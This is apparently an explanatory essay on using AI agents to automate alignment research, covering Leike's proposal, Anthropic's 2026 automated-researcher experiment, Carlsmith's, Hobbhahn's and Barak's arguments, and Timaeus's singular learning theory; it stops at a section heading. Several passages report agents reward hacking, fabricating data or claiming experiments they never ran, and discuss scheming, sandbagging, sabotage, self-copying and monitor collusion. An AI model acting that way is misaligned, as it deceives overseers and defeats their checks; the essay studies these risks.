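# Using AI to speed up AI safety research: the case for, the case against, and the example of Timaeus

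## What automating alignment research means and which tasks could be delegated

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of it resembles engineering, such as measuring how often a chatbot flatters or deceives its users and then changing its training to reduce this. Other work is closer to mathematics or philosophy, such as defining exactly what it would mean for a system to hide its aims. In automated alignment research, AI systems do a substantial part of the work, from single tasks to whole projects.

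Most of the systems that do this work are AI agents. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a code environment, that works towards a goal in many steps. For example, it writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Interpretability often comes up in discussions of what agents could take over. It is the study of how the inner workings of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. A large network consists of billions of numbers set by training, so its builders cannot simply read off why it gave a certain answer. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compares the field's goal to an MRI scanner precise enough to show a model's inner workings in full.

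### From a proposal of 2022 to the agents of 2026

In March 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. In his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, he called this a minimal viable product for alignment. He doubted that people could count on solving the whole problem by themselves, but thought this smaller goal might be within reach. The system would not have to surpass the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. He also thought that judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one, so a researcher might ask for a million ideas and keep the best. The field was short of people at the time, and automation would let it use computing power to do more research. The main drawback Leike named is that a system able to do alignment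 research would be close to one that speeds up AI development in general.

OpenAI adopted the proposal as company policy in August 2022. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) lists training AI systems to do alignment research as one of three pillars, and predicts that human researchers will spend more and more of their effort reviewing such work instead of producing it. It also lists limitations, including that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous if it isn't properly aligned.

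OpenAI made a much larger commitment in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to solve within four years the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on a vast scale. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike explained that the team would first make an artificial researcher it could trust, then use it on the rest of the problem. To make this researcher trustworthy, the team planned to train it with other AI systems assisting human judges. Methods like this, which let people supervise AI work they cannot fully check themselves, are called scalable oversight. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour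 and suspicious internal activity, and finally train some models to be misaligned to test whether its methods caught them.

OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team lasted less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told *Fortune* that it never received close to that share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI did not respond to *Fortune*. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether its method works, since the company hardly tried it at the promised scale.

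One thing the team did publish, in December 2023, was a study of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents of 2026 took up the same problem. In the experiment that Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes, nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 each received a place to run code, a forum shared with the other copies, storage, and access to a server that scored their ideas. A weak model played the teacher and a stronger one the pupil, in the way that people may one day have to teach systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that the pupil recovered:

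score = (pupil's result − teacher's result) / (pupil's best possible result − teacher's result)

The agents were given a vague starting direction and otherwise chose for themselves what to try. They beat the score that two human researchers had reached in a week, on a scale where 0 means the pupil ends up no better than its teacher and 1 means it reaches its full potential. By August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training fixes for known faults such as deception and flattery, one fault at a time.

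Some organisations now build their plans around such agents. For example, the leaders and researchers of Timaeus, a small non-profit founded in October 2023 to apply a mathematical theory of learning to interpretability and alignment, joined Resolution in June 2026. Resolution is a new non-profit that makes automated research central to its plan.

### Checkable and fuzzy tasks

In both 2026 experiments, the agents' task was to raise a numerical score. Anthropic chose its problem because progress could be scored this way, and warns that most alignment problems cannot be measured nearly as neatly.

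A checkable task is one whose result can be scored easily and reliably, for instance by a test, a benchmark or a proof checker. A fuzzy task is one whose result only expert opinion can judge, such as whether a definition captures the right concern. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) treat these as the ends of a spectrum in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. They add that people can judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write down a full rule for doing so. The difficult tasks are those on which people make systematic errors, because asking more people does not correct them.

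The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research into three kinds. The first aims only to increase a number. In the second, normal science, researchers disagree about what an experiment means, but the next experiment can prove them wrong, and people have a good record of judging such work. In the third, conceptual research, people think and argue until they reach a view, but never see the answer. Carlsmith places much of alignment research in the second category and is hopeful about automating it. He worries about the conceptual part, which includes formalising concepts, describing threats and setting overall strategy.

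Alignment research requires more of these fuzzy judgements than ordinary AI development does. Developers can measure how well a coding model codes, but researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm to see whether it would. They rely instead on substitutes such as honesty tests, weaker models, and signals from inside the network. Deciding how much those substitutes reveal about what the powerful model would do is also a fuzzy judgement.

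Scores can be misleading even on checkable tasks because of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. One of Anthropic's agents noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and told the pupil to give that answer and ignore its teacher. This raised the score, but nobody learned anything about teaching from it.

### A research project, stage by stage

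A single project mixes tasks of all these grades, so the question of what to delegate needs an answer for each stage.

For a literature survey, an agent receives a topic and access to papers and returns a summary with references. A person can check whether the references support the summary. Omissions are harder to catch, because the summary gives no sign of a paper the agent missed. Agents do have the advantage of knowing about many fields. *You and Your Research Agent*, an account by the interpretability company Goodfire of its own practice, mentions a genomics model that reacted oddly to the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine-learning specialist might miss their significance, while an agent immediately recognises them as DNA's three stop codons. But agents lack unpublished knowledge, such as the failed attempts and half-formed doubts in a team's chat threads.

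Framing the question means turning a concern into a question that a project could answer. The agent gets the concern, perhaps with notes on earlier work, and returns candidate questions. No test separates the good questions from the dull ones, so choosing takes research taste, the learned judgement of which questions, definitions and experiments are worth pursuing. Whether the choice was good may become clear only when the project is over. Anthropic chose the question for its nine agents and gave each a different direction to explore. Without separate directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Agents seem better at framing questions once there is a first result, and Goodfire found their proposals for follow-up experiments surprisingly good.

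The next task is drafting definitions. For example, researchers may worry that a model behaves well only while it has signs that people are watching. Someone has to decide what counts as a sign and how large a change in behaviour counts as a difference. An agent can turn the loose idea into ten formal definitions, each with cases that it includes and excludes. Part of the checking is mechanical, since a definition that contradicts itself or misclassifies an agreed case can be rejected. Experts must then judge whether the remaining definitions still capture the worry, and they may disagree.

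Code is the clearest candidate for delegation. An agent writes a program from a specification, and people check it with tests or by reproducing a figure they already trust. But a program can pass its tests and still spoil the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file scheming_test.py. Scheming means that an AI system deliberately hides its aims from the people who oversee it, and a model that can read the file name has a strong hint that it is being tested.

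An agent that runs experiments receives the code, a computing budget, and either a fixed plan or a score to raise. It returns measurements, plots and a write-up. Repeating the experiments and testing the results on data the agent has never had access to will catch many errors. Goodfire has its agents work in a notebook, a file that keeps code, output and comments together, so that a person can retrace what happened. This helps because the agents tend to be too optimistic about their results. An agent that cannot download a dataset may generate artificial data that show the expected trend. It may also present a mediocre score as meaningful or accept a perfect score caused by a bug. Most experiments have no equivalent of the test suite that shows a programmer when a job is finished.

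Labelling a model's internal features is a task specific to interpretability. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, and each feature then needs a label. An AI agent receives passages on which the feature is strongly active and returns a short description, such as "dates in legal documents". To test the description, a second model uses it to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and researchers compare the prediction with the feature's actual activity. They can also activate the feature artificially and see whether the model's output changes as the label implies. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando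 (2026) turn this into a loop in which an agent proposes competing explanations, writes prompts to distinguish them, scores the results and revises the explanations. A second loop looks for features that nobody has asked about by generating sets of prompts and retrieving the features that best separate one set from another.

In an audit, the agent looks for faults in a finished model. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez's research agenda from January 2026, describes a system for this that does not yet exist in full. An expert asks in plain language why the model gave an answer. The agent turns the question into a hypothesis about the model's internals, locates the parts responsible, and explains them in the expert's terms. For example, a doctor might learn that the model linked a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency because of an assumption about age, and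 object that the assumption does not fit this patient. The agent then edits the model and verifies the edit. Researchers could test whether such explanations help experts catch mistakes, and whether the edit fixes similar cases without damaging others. Anyone can confirm a reported fault by reproducing it, but a report that finds no fault may only mean that the search was poor.

An AI agent can be given a precise mathematical statement to prove. If it writes the proof in a formal language, a proof checker (a program that verifies each step) can check it almost perfectly. A mathematician still has to check proofs written in ordinary prose, and Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false proofs among the known errors of current models. Neither check shows that the theorem applies to real models. For example, a proof that some training method yields honest answers may rest on an assumption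 that no real model meets.

Agents can also judge results by reviewing a study's code, data and write-up, then listing faults or giving a verdict. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, presents a framework for checking whether a study followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same result when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. It reports that some agents claim to have run an ablation study, in which researchers switch off part of a model to see what changes, when the code shows they haven't. Researchers can test an AI reviewer by planting errors in sound work and counting how many it finds, but the planted errors may differ from those that agents make.

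Finally, someone has to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to use. This calls for an overall safety assessment, which judges from all the evidence how likely the system is to be dangerous. An agent would receive the test results, audits and theoretical arguments and return a probability with its reasons. People can check the parts of the assessment, but they can't directly check the probability before the system is in use, and errors could go unnoticed. This problem is central to Bowkis and colleagues' case against relying on automation.

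### Why interpretability may be easier to automate

Several of the better-defined tasks in that list belong to interpretability. Some researchers expect this field to be automated before other alignment work, partly because its experiments are convenient to run. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* calls it a "dream problem" for research agents because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test a causal claim by altering the network and observing the result.

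The argument goes further, because one could score whole methods as well as single findings. Suppose an agent invents a new way of analysing networks. A second agent then has to make predictions about a model, once with the analysis and once without it. The prediction tasks should be expensive to solve from behaviour alone but cheap to verify afterwards. Which training examples would improve the model most? At which word of its answer does the model's confidence in its conclusion first pass 90 per cent? Brute force can establish the right answers once, and those answers will then serve to score any number of methods. In symbols, the score of a method M is

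S(M) = average over hidden tasks t of R_t(accuracy gained with M, computation saved with M)

where R_t is a reward that rises with both quantities. The inventing agent never sees the hidden tasks, so a trick that fits one task earns it little. To score well, M has to pick up structure in the network that is useful for many purposes.

Much other alignment research offers no such score. Nobody can write down a metric in advance for the problem of precisely defining power-seeking or corrigibility (a system's readiness to let people correct it), because finding the metric is the problem. A score also guards against self-deception. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, another FAR.AI talk, stresses how easily researchers fool themselves without an objective task, but adds that the task should be a decent proxy for what ultimately matters.

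The argument is weakest on that last condition. A method could top the ranking by bundling separate predictors, without helping people understand the network any better. It could also miss the worst dangers. If every scoring task involves short texts, good scores give little reason to think that the method would expose a plan stretching over months. And if the task is to find situations in which a model behaves badly, another model usually has to decide what counts as bad, and a hard enough search will instead find cases that the judge gets wrong. So there is good reason to expect automation to produce better interpretability tools early, but it is much more doubtful that people could use those tools to certify a model as safe.

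### Framing questions as the bottleneck

David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) argues that the scarce skill in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions and choosing among them, and that execution is rapidly becoming less scarce.

Africa bases his forecast of how soon AI will take over a task on five properties: how easily someone can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists for that type of work, and how many fields it must combine. Specified technical work, such as training an SAE on a given layer with given settings, does well on these. In March 2026, Africa expected near-full automation of most such work within six to twelve months. Open-ended technical work, such as finding out what an SAE feature represents or designing a new test for flattery, comes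 next. In his middle scenario, agents can handle tasks of about a week by mid-2027, which is enough to take over open-ended experimental work but not a full research cycle.

Formalisation is poorly suited to delegation, because a researcher cannot define deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it without knowing what the test should measure. Africa thinks AI can help by generating, for example, twenty definitions for a person to weigh. He estimates the gain at roughly a factor of two and expects no leap within eighteen months. Three of the five research agendas he considered state explicitly that the right precise questions have not yet been found. He expects strategic judgement, such as deciding which direction the field should take, to be automated last. The advice for funders is therefore to stop funding people mainly to implement things and instead fund senior researchers with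 good taste, whose time becomes more valuable as implementation takes less human work.

Africa can cite benchmarks to support his forecast for execution. He calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation thin and asks readers to tell him of any good benchmark, so there he relies on conversations with people in the field and his own experience. He also names developments that would undo the forecast. Tools that quickly derive testable predictions from a definition would make formalisation easier to check, and a system might be able to replace taste with enough search.

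Anthropic suggests that its agents may have made up for a lack of taste by running many cheap experiments, and that the bottleneck could move from producing ideas to evaluating them. The experiment does not yet contradict Africa's claim, because people chose the problem, defined the score and built the server that computed it before the agents started work. It therefore tested search within a well-framed question. A real test of the claim would give agents a vague concern and have experts blindly compare the agents' questions with those of experienced researchers.

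### A small project, divided up

In one project, Goodfire had an agent find out which neurons let GPT-2, an old and small language model, recite the digits of pi, and whether the model stores the digits redundantly. Memorisation matters for safety because models can also memorise private data. The table shows one reasonable way to divide a project like this between people and agents. The marks are a judgement about 2026 agents, and Goodfire may have divided the work differently.

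| Task | What the agent returns | How to check it | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what about memorisation is worth knowing | Suggestions, if anyone wants them | Expert opinion | Left to people |
| Survey earlier work | A summary with references | Open the references; ask a specialist what is missing | Delegable with checks |
| Define when neurons are "responsible" for the digits | Several candidate definitions | Experts look for cases in which each would mislead | Left to people |
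| Write code that switches off chosen neurons | A program | With nothing switched off, the output must match that of the untouched model | Delegable |
| Search for sets of neurons whose removal stops the recital | Ranked sets with measurements | Run it again; compare with random sets of the same size | Delegable |
| Describe what these neurons respond to | Short labels | Use the labels to predict activity on new text | Delegable with checks |
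| Write up whether the model stores the digits redundantly | A draft with its evidence | A second agent looks for errors, then a person reads the draft against the notebook | Delegable with checks |
| Decide whether the finding applies to private data in a large commercial model | A first argument at most | No direct test within the project | Left to people |

The third row matters more to the project's worth than its size suggests. Switching off neurons that the model needs for all text will also stop it from reciting pi. A careless definition would count those neurons as the store of the digits, and an agent could then carry out every later step correctly and still answer the wrong question. A better definition would require that the model can still write ordinary text and use numbers in other ways after the neurons are switched off.

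Delegated tasks that need checking still take human time. Goodfire finds that the time people have for verification is the main limit on how many experiments its agents can usefully run, so it uses critic agents to catch errors before a person reviews the work. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

### Assistance, supervised automation and handover

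Lists of tasks don't show how much control people keep over the research as a whole. Much confusion comes from using the word "automation" for arrangements with different degrees of human control.

In AI-assisted research, a person runs the project and gives an AI system individual tasks. The person reviews every result before anything else builds on it. For example, a researcher might ask for twenty possible definitions and discard nineteen.

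In supervised automation, agents do more of the work themselves. They propose ideas, test them and decide what to try next, while people set the goal and inspect the results. The 2026 experiments are of this kind, as is the early stage in the sketch by Bowkis and colleagues. In that stage, agents optimise against measures that people have chosen, build test environments and watch for misbehaviour, and people assemble the safety assessment. In the later stage, agents also invent the measures and increasingly draft the assessments, and people become more like a research funder that evaluates its grantees' work. People still supervise, but agents make many of the judgements that the outcome depends on.

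Full handover begins when people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the goal that Leike set in 2022. AI systems could match the best human researchers at every task while people continued to evaluate their work. This evaluation need not slow the systems down if people step in only when they find a problem. As long as people can judge the research itself, they don't need to know much about the system that produced it. Once they can't, as in a full handover, they have to rely on evidence about the system: how it was trained, how it behaves on tasks where people do know the answer, and what interpretability shows about its internals. Someone can therefore favour supervised automation today and still reject handover.

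People disagree about how much alignment research to automate and how quickly. Some researchers want to automate it as early as possible, because human researchers alone may be too few and too slow to keep up with AI development. Timaeus and Resolution want to make automated research central to a programme that also draws on a mathematical theory of how models learn. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could give false assurance by producing convincing safety assessments with errors that nobody notices. Other critics argue that the AI agents used for this research will do more to make AI systems powerful than to make them safe.

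## The case for automating alignment research as early as possible

People who want to automate alignment research early begin by pointing out that an AI company can get more AI labour by buying more computers, but can't make human researchers think faster that way.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith set out the case at length in his 2025 essay and in a talk at Anthropic the same month. He describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems, which then speed it up further. In the safety loop, AI systems that people can use safely help make the next ones safe.

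Carlsmith argues that working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, and that a strong capabilities loop would leave little time for it. Unless the problem turns out to be easy, a developer whose safety research stays at human speed would have to either hold its capabilities back until the researchers catch up or go ahead with systems that it doesn't know how to make safe. Carlsmith supports holding back, but worries that doing so on a large scale, such as through a long global pause, will be hard to achieve. If the world manages only a short delay, the outcome depends heavily on how much safety research gets done in that time, and AI systems could do far more of it than people could.

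The urgency of this argument depends on how strong the capabilities loop is. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak thought one could perhaps already see the growth of capabilities bending upwards, as developers began to use AI to build AI. He added that one had to squint to see it, and he called his graphs fake, so this is an informed impression and not a measurement.

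Carlsmith uses "AI for AI safety" to mean any use of AI labour that helps a civilisation cope with the alignment problem, and alignment research is only one example. AI systems could also forecast risks, find security holes before attackers do, or help design chips that let inspectors monitor how much computing power a developer uses. He expects much of this work to be easier to judge than conceptual alignment research. Some of it would also make rivals more likely to slow down, because they could check on each other.

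### An easier target than superintelligence

Carlsmith's second argument would apply even with plenty of time. He uses Leike's idea of a minimal viable product for alignment, which he defines as AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts.

People do better to aim for an automated alignment researcher first, whether or not they could align a superintelligence by themselves. If they could, they could also build the automated researcher, because a weaker system should be no harder to align, and with its help they would finish sooner. If they could not, the automated researcher might still be within their reach, and it might be able to do the rest.

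Building a tool first is worthwhile when the job is hard, the tool would help a lot, and the tool is much easier to build than the job is to do. Carlsmith gives folding the laundry as a case where it isn't worthwhile. Someone could argue that aligning a superintelligence fails the last condition, because nearly all the difficulty lies in making an automated researcher trustworthy. Carlsmith doubts this because he expects superintelligence to bring problems of its own.

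He also recognises that many opponents object less to the route than to the risk of relying on AI systems that aren't aligned well enough. Comparing the two routes shows that careful people would lose nothing by aiming for the lesser system, but it doesn't answer this objection, because a company in a hurry might declare its system trustworthy too early.

### Failures without scheming

Carlsmith thinks safe automation has "a real shot" if people can evaluate the research, deal with possible scheming, and commit enough time and resources. He first discusses evaluation without scheming, because AI systems can produce bad research even when they have no hidden aims. They may flatter their reviewers' opinions or hack the reward, or the reviewers may not know how to judge the result. Alignment is also harder to automate because it is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent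 work to train on, and a company may never do the tedious work of adapting its systems to the task.

Many of these problems also hinder profitable work, including capabilities research, so companies have good reason to solve them. Carlsmith takes only some comfort from this. A company can repeat a training run ruined by a bug, but it may not get another chance if it relies on a flawed argument that a dangerous system is safe. Companies might also automate sciences such as biology only after AI development has already accelerated, too late for alignment research to benefit from the lessons.

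People usually judge a piece of research together with whoever produced it. An employer who reviews a programmer's code, for example, may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that the programmer hid on purpose. The review is still good enough if the employer has independent reason to think the programmer is honest. Studies of an AI system's behaviour could provide a similar reason to trust it. For example, if people can check easy and medium physics problems but not hard ones, they can train a system on the easy problems and test it on the medium ones. The results are some evidence of how far to trust the system on the hard problems.

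This leads to a plan in two stages. Developers first automate the empirical research, which experiments can check. They then use a great deal of it to improve the methods for judging conceptual research. Carlsmith has several experiments in mind:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
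- Write philosophical arguments with subtle errors, find people who miss the errors, and see whether help from AI lets them do better.
- Train a model only on data up to a certain date and test its forecasts against what happened next.

He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build a full automated researcher this way without making major conceptual advances themselves, much as someone could build an AI physicist without first doing much physics.

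Progress on the judging methods has been slow. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reports that his team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard fuzzy tasks and made almost no progress. The team isn't sure why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has known answers don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that add reasoning don't help. Leike considers automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task itself, but doesn't think it necessarily has to wait for a solution. His report doesn't affect the empirical stage of Carlsmith's plan, but it makes it less safe to assume that success there will carry over to conceptual work.

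### Failures that involve scheming

Scheming makes each of these problems worse. A scheming system could sabotage research in ways designed to survive later checks, whereas a system that hacks its reward only needs to get past the current one. It could also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse work than it can. Or it could use its position in the project to manipulate staff or copy itself to computers outside the developer's control. The good record of human science is less reassuring here, because scientists have rarely had to deal with much deliberate sabotage when reviewing each other's work.

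Carlsmith sees three ways in which automation could still be safe. The first is that scheming may not arise in the first systems able to do the research. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, and expected that the first automated researchers might resemble them if they arrived soon. An AI system can also contribute to a field with long-term aims without having such aims itself, for instance by doing limited tasks one at a time. The hope that scheming will not arise weakens as new models and training methods move further from those of 2025.

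If scheming arises, developers may be able to detect and prevent it. AI systems much less capable than the best human researchers could already help with that work.

Carlsmith's last option, which he says should scare us, is to get useful research from systems that are scheming. Developers would have to overcome sandbagging, remove the systems' opportunities to do serious harm, and check every result thoroughly enough to catch sabotage. If this worked, they would be in what he calls a "sweet spot", where the systems do a lot of good research but cannot cause a catastrophe. He would first look for another plan, such as holding back capabilities. If developers did use scheming systems, he would want them to stop as soon as they had enough research to rule out scheming in later systems. He is more hopeful about this option for experiments and mathematics than for conceptual work, where people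 would struggle to catch sabotage.

Even a trustworthy automated researcher is of little use to a company that gives it too little computing power or starts too late. Carlsmith admits that he has no clever answer to this beyond companies spending the money and the world making time for the research. He thinks rushing the research while AI capabilities accelerate would be extremely dangerous, so he wants developers to hold back capabilities even if automation succeeds.

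He also concedes that the idea could do harm. Companies could use it as cover for reckless development, and people could become complacent about the human work that has to come first. He sees these as reasons to guard against misuse and plan in detail, not as evidence that the idea is wrong. He is no more comforted by the alternatives, which include hoping that the problem is easy, relying on a long global pause, and using AI to develop digital copies of human brains that could do the research at computer speed.

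### Building the pipelines before the models are ready

All of this preparation can start before AI systems can do research by themselves. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a post published in April 2025 as a personal view, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues that it should start immediately. He rejects the plan of building an AI system as good as a top researcher and then asking it to solve alignment. He argues that people would have no grounds for trusting the system, that the request is far too vague, and that they couldn't judge the system's answer unless they had already worked out how to recognise a good one.

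Hobbhahn separates two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, people design a procedure and AI systems carry it out, for example by writing thousands of test scenarios or attacking a model to find weaknesses. In research automation, AI systems also come up with the ideas. He thought the models of April 2025 were good enough for many pipelines, but was much more sceptical about research. The models have since improved. By August 2026, the best method found by Anthropic's agents outperformed experienced researchers' ideas on one well-defined type of problem.

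A good pipeline should improve safety work on the day a new model comes out, just as a coding assistant improves as soon as its maker plugs in a better model. Hobbhahn's main example is monitoring, in which one AI model watches another and flags suspicious actions. Before the new model arrives, the developer prepares tests for whether a monitor would collude with the model it watches, whether a model deliberately underperforms, and whether it is badly misaligned. The developer also prepares jobs for the new model, such as searching for security holes. When the model arrives, the developer tests it and then starts it on the jobs under supervision, so that each system helps make its successor safer.

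Hobbhahn thinks a period of three months to three years could largely decide whether AI turns out well or badly. Starting early helps because some of the necessary changes take months or years, however clever the AI systems are. These include securing hardware, changing a company's culture, and persuading managers to give up computing power when everyone wants it. The order of the work matters too. For example, researchers need ways to measure and reduce a model's ability to recognise tests before they can trust the other results.

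Hobbhahn expects better models to soon make almost all of today's work on automation tools obsolete. He still wants it done because it would give a head start of at least a few months on each new generation of models. This is reasonable if the tools take little effort to build, but he doesn't estimate how much human research the work would displace in the meantime.

His funding proposal at least limits how much a funder could lose. The funder would give a small organisation $2.5 million to automate one safety idea: $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for experiments, and $400,000 for a final series of runs, each costing twice as much as the one before. If safety improved predictably with spending, the funder would pay for larger runs; otherwise, the organisation would close or try something else.

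A reader replied to Hobbhahn's post that if empirical work speeds up and theory doesn't, they expect AI systems to start improving themselves before anyone has a theory of alignment that would hold for superintelligence. Hobbhahn's forecast gives this some support, since he expects entirely new approaches to interpretability to be harder to automate than a typical capabilities project.

### How much faster a project could go

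A simple calculation shows how much the slow parts matter. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that a project takes people 100 working days, that they can delegate 60 per cent of it, and that agents do this part 20 times faster. The agents need 3 days instead of 60. The other 40 days stay as they were, so the project takes 43 days and runs about 2.3 times faster. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

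where p is the share of the time that people can delegate and s is how many times faster the agents do that share. Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. With p = 0.6, the speed-up never exceeds 2.5, because even agents that finished instantly would leave 40 days of human work.

| Share delegated | Speed-up with agents 20 times faster | Upper limit, however fast the agents |
|---|---|---|
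| 60% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 20 |

Once agents are 20 times faster, further gains in their speed can save at most three more days. If people instead halved their own part, they would save 20 days and the project would run 4.3 times faster. Running many projects at once doesn't remove this limit, because each one still takes 40 days of somebody's time. If people need 10 extra days to review the agents' work, the speed-up falls from 2.3 to 1.9.

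The tasks left to people, such as choosing the question, fixing the definitions and judging what a result means, soon determine the pace. Like Africa, Hobbhahn expects ideas to matter more once agents can carry out projects cheaply. He therefore suggests that researchers in some fields spend much of their time writing detailed proposals for future agents, and that they also work out measures of success that are hard to game. People would do the same amount of work, but some of it earlier. If they have done 15 of their 40 days in advance, the project takes only 28 days once the agents are available, which is 3.6 times faster than before.

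The calculation also shows why Carlsmith cares so much about automating conceptual research. If a field delegates its experiments but still does its thinking at human speed, it reaches the limit early, and a gain of two or three times may be too small to keep up with a strong capabilities loop. The same limit applies to capabilities research, although some critics think more of that work can be delegated.

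### Barak's objections

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), Barak argued that an "AI scientist" will not solve the safety problem. He was referring to a plan in which developers first build AI that is expert at AI research, then use it to solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful AI.

Barak doesn't expect a pause in which the middle step could happen. AI systems are good at some things and bad at others, so they won't become expert researchers on one clear date. Companies in many countries are also adopting AI, at a pace that varies by industry. By the time a truly superhuman safety researcher exists, AI will already be in use where it can do enormous harm.

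He also expects no single brilliant insight for the AI scientist to find. Like computer security, safety will need many imperfect layers of defence, and developers have to build some of them in advance. Using AI to find holes in software would be of little use without a secure way to send updates to people's devices. People are also slow to act on what they know. In 1996, experts knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks followed in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020. An AI scientist would also be exposed to attack, since it has to browse the web and use other people's software.

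These are strong objections to a plan that follows that fixed order, but gradual automation doesn't require a pause or a single insight. In Hobbhahn's version, each generation of AI systems works on the safety of the next while deployment continues. This produces a steady supply of better tests, better monitors and fixes for weaknesses, which are the layers Barak asks for. Barak also says people should use AI for safety research, and he expects it to make researchers much more productive.

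Unlike many supporters of automation, Barak would reserve a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power for safety at all times. Some of the others would use each new system for safety work first and for everything else later. Agents suit Barak's approach because they turn computing power into research, so a fixed share of a growing total would produce more and more safety research. But the developer would need methods that keep improving as spending rises. Hobbhahn asks which safety method could turn a billion dollars' worth of computing into predictable gains, and leaves the question open.

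A reader replying to Barak's post argues that gradual automation can work if developers rule out one early danger, a system that only pretends to be aligned. In the reader's view, developers could then keep finding and fixing faults by trial and error, and later use AI to solve the remaining problems one by one. Barak agreed that the danger is very important, but preferred to define it as a system that follows its rules during testing and breaks them when it can tell that nobody is looking.

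Even with gradual automation, there is no pause in AI development, so each round of safety work has to be ready before the next system is in wide use. Faster agents don't shorten delays like the one with MD5. In March 2026 Barak found that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement wasn't keeping up with the rising stakes.

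## The research that Timaeus set out to speed up

Timaeus studies how training data determines what a neural network learns. It started in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By early 2025, it had eight people, planned to grow to as many as 12, and had about $2.5 million for the year. It works closely with Daniel Murfet's research group at the University of Melbourne. Most of its research uses singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed well before anyone applied it to language models.

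Developers control a model's behaviour mostly through its training data. This control is indirect, because two models can give the same answers during training and behave differently afterwards. Timaeus wants to understand how the data leads to the behaviour. It claims that training data shapes the loss landscape, which shapes the course of learning, which determines the algorithms a model ends up with. The loss is a number that measures how badly a model predicts its data. The landscape is like terrain in which each point is one possible setting of the model's parameters and the height is the loss at that setting. If the claim is right, researchers could study the landscape around a trained model to work out which algorithms it uses, and change the data to get different ones.

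### The local learning coefficient

Training takes a model to a low point in this landscape. Many other settings around that point usually work just as well, for example because a change in one weight can cancel a change in another. Statisticians call such models singular. Much of classical statistics doesn't apply to them because it assumes that each setting gives a different model.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much freedom the parameters have around a trained setting w*. Choose a small tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks roughly as a power of it:

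V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and the formula leaves out a slowly changing logarithmic factor. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. A model with a high LLC is complex in the sense that its parameters have to be set precisely.

Two models with a single parameter illustrate this. If the loss is w², it stays below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). The volume is the length of this interval, 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. When the tolerance falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the interval for w² shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, while the one for w⁴ only shrinks from about 0.63 to 0.2. The bottom of the w⁴ valley is flatter, so the parameter can be specified less precisely.

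With more parameters, each direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance adds 1/2 to the LLC, and a direction that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. A classical model with d parameters therefore has an LLC of d/2, while a neural network's can be far lower. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of the loss (u + v)². It has two parameters, but raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the LLC is 1/2 instead of 1.

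### Fit against complexity

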